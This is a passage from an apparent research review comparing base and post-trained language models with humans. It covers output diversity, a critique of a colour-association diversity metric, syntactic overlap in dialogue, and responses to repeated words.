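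No model was as diverse as people, and models with preference training were generally less diverse than models with other fine-tuning or none. In four of the study's five pairs of models, both models had been fine-tuned. Only the LLaMA-2 pair included a base model. The results therefore mainly show the effect of adding preference training to SFT, and provide little evidence about SFT itself. However, Murthy and colleagues list Mistral-Instruct among the models without preference training, so the plausibility results for Mistral probably come closer to isolating the effect of SFT.

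The measure for colours has a problem of its own. For each word, it compares the distance between one person's two colours, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$, with the average distance between different people's colours, $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$:

$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{\lvert \Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s) \rvert}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$S$ is the set of people. The average for real people was 15.82. If every simulated person picked black or white at random, and the two colors were 100 apart, the internal distance would be 0 half the time and 100 otherwise. The population distance would average 50, so $d_w$ would be about 35. That is more than twice the human average, even though all the simulated people share the same associations. As written, the measure falls whenever a model's answers become less random. A lower score after preference training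 could therefore reflect narrower output probabilities, with no loss of variety in the underlying concepts.

### Differences in generated text

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base and post-trained models continue the same openings, and reports that the post-trained models' continuations are less like naturally occurring human text.

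Differences in length or structure can distort comparisons of base and tuned models' outputs. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, examined conversations in which models had replaced one of the speakers. In all eight pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version repeated more of the grammatical patterns from the other person's last turn. But tuned replies contained more grammatical structure, so they overlapped more even with unrelated sentences. When the amount of structure was held equal, a tuned model's odds of reusing a given pattern were about 40% lower than a base model's. Tuned replies were closer in meaning to the preceding turn than base replies, but human replies were further from it than either, so a reply that stays closer to the topic is not necessarily more humanlike.

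### Responses to repeated words

In the labelling task from *Automatic or Controlled?*, repeating a noun helped every base model, whether one or 15 other words came in between. In most instruct models, the gain shrank with distance, and two of them ended up favouring the right label less than at first. People's response times fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds over four appearances of a noun, and this benefit also shrank with distance but never reversed. The instruct models were therefore more like people than the base models were in their sensitivity to distance, but less like them in how consistently they benefited from repetition. These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, so SFT may not be responsible for either difference.

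The paper concludes that base models process repeated words automatically, whereas instruct models re-evaluate them in context. However, the earlier labels were also in the text, and a model can copy a label without processing the noun's meaning again. When the researchers replaced those labels with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of their gain, so most of it depended on having the earlier labels in the text. Seven of the eight instruct models became less likely to favour the right label, which may partly reflect confusion over a conversation in which every previous answer was a row of dots.
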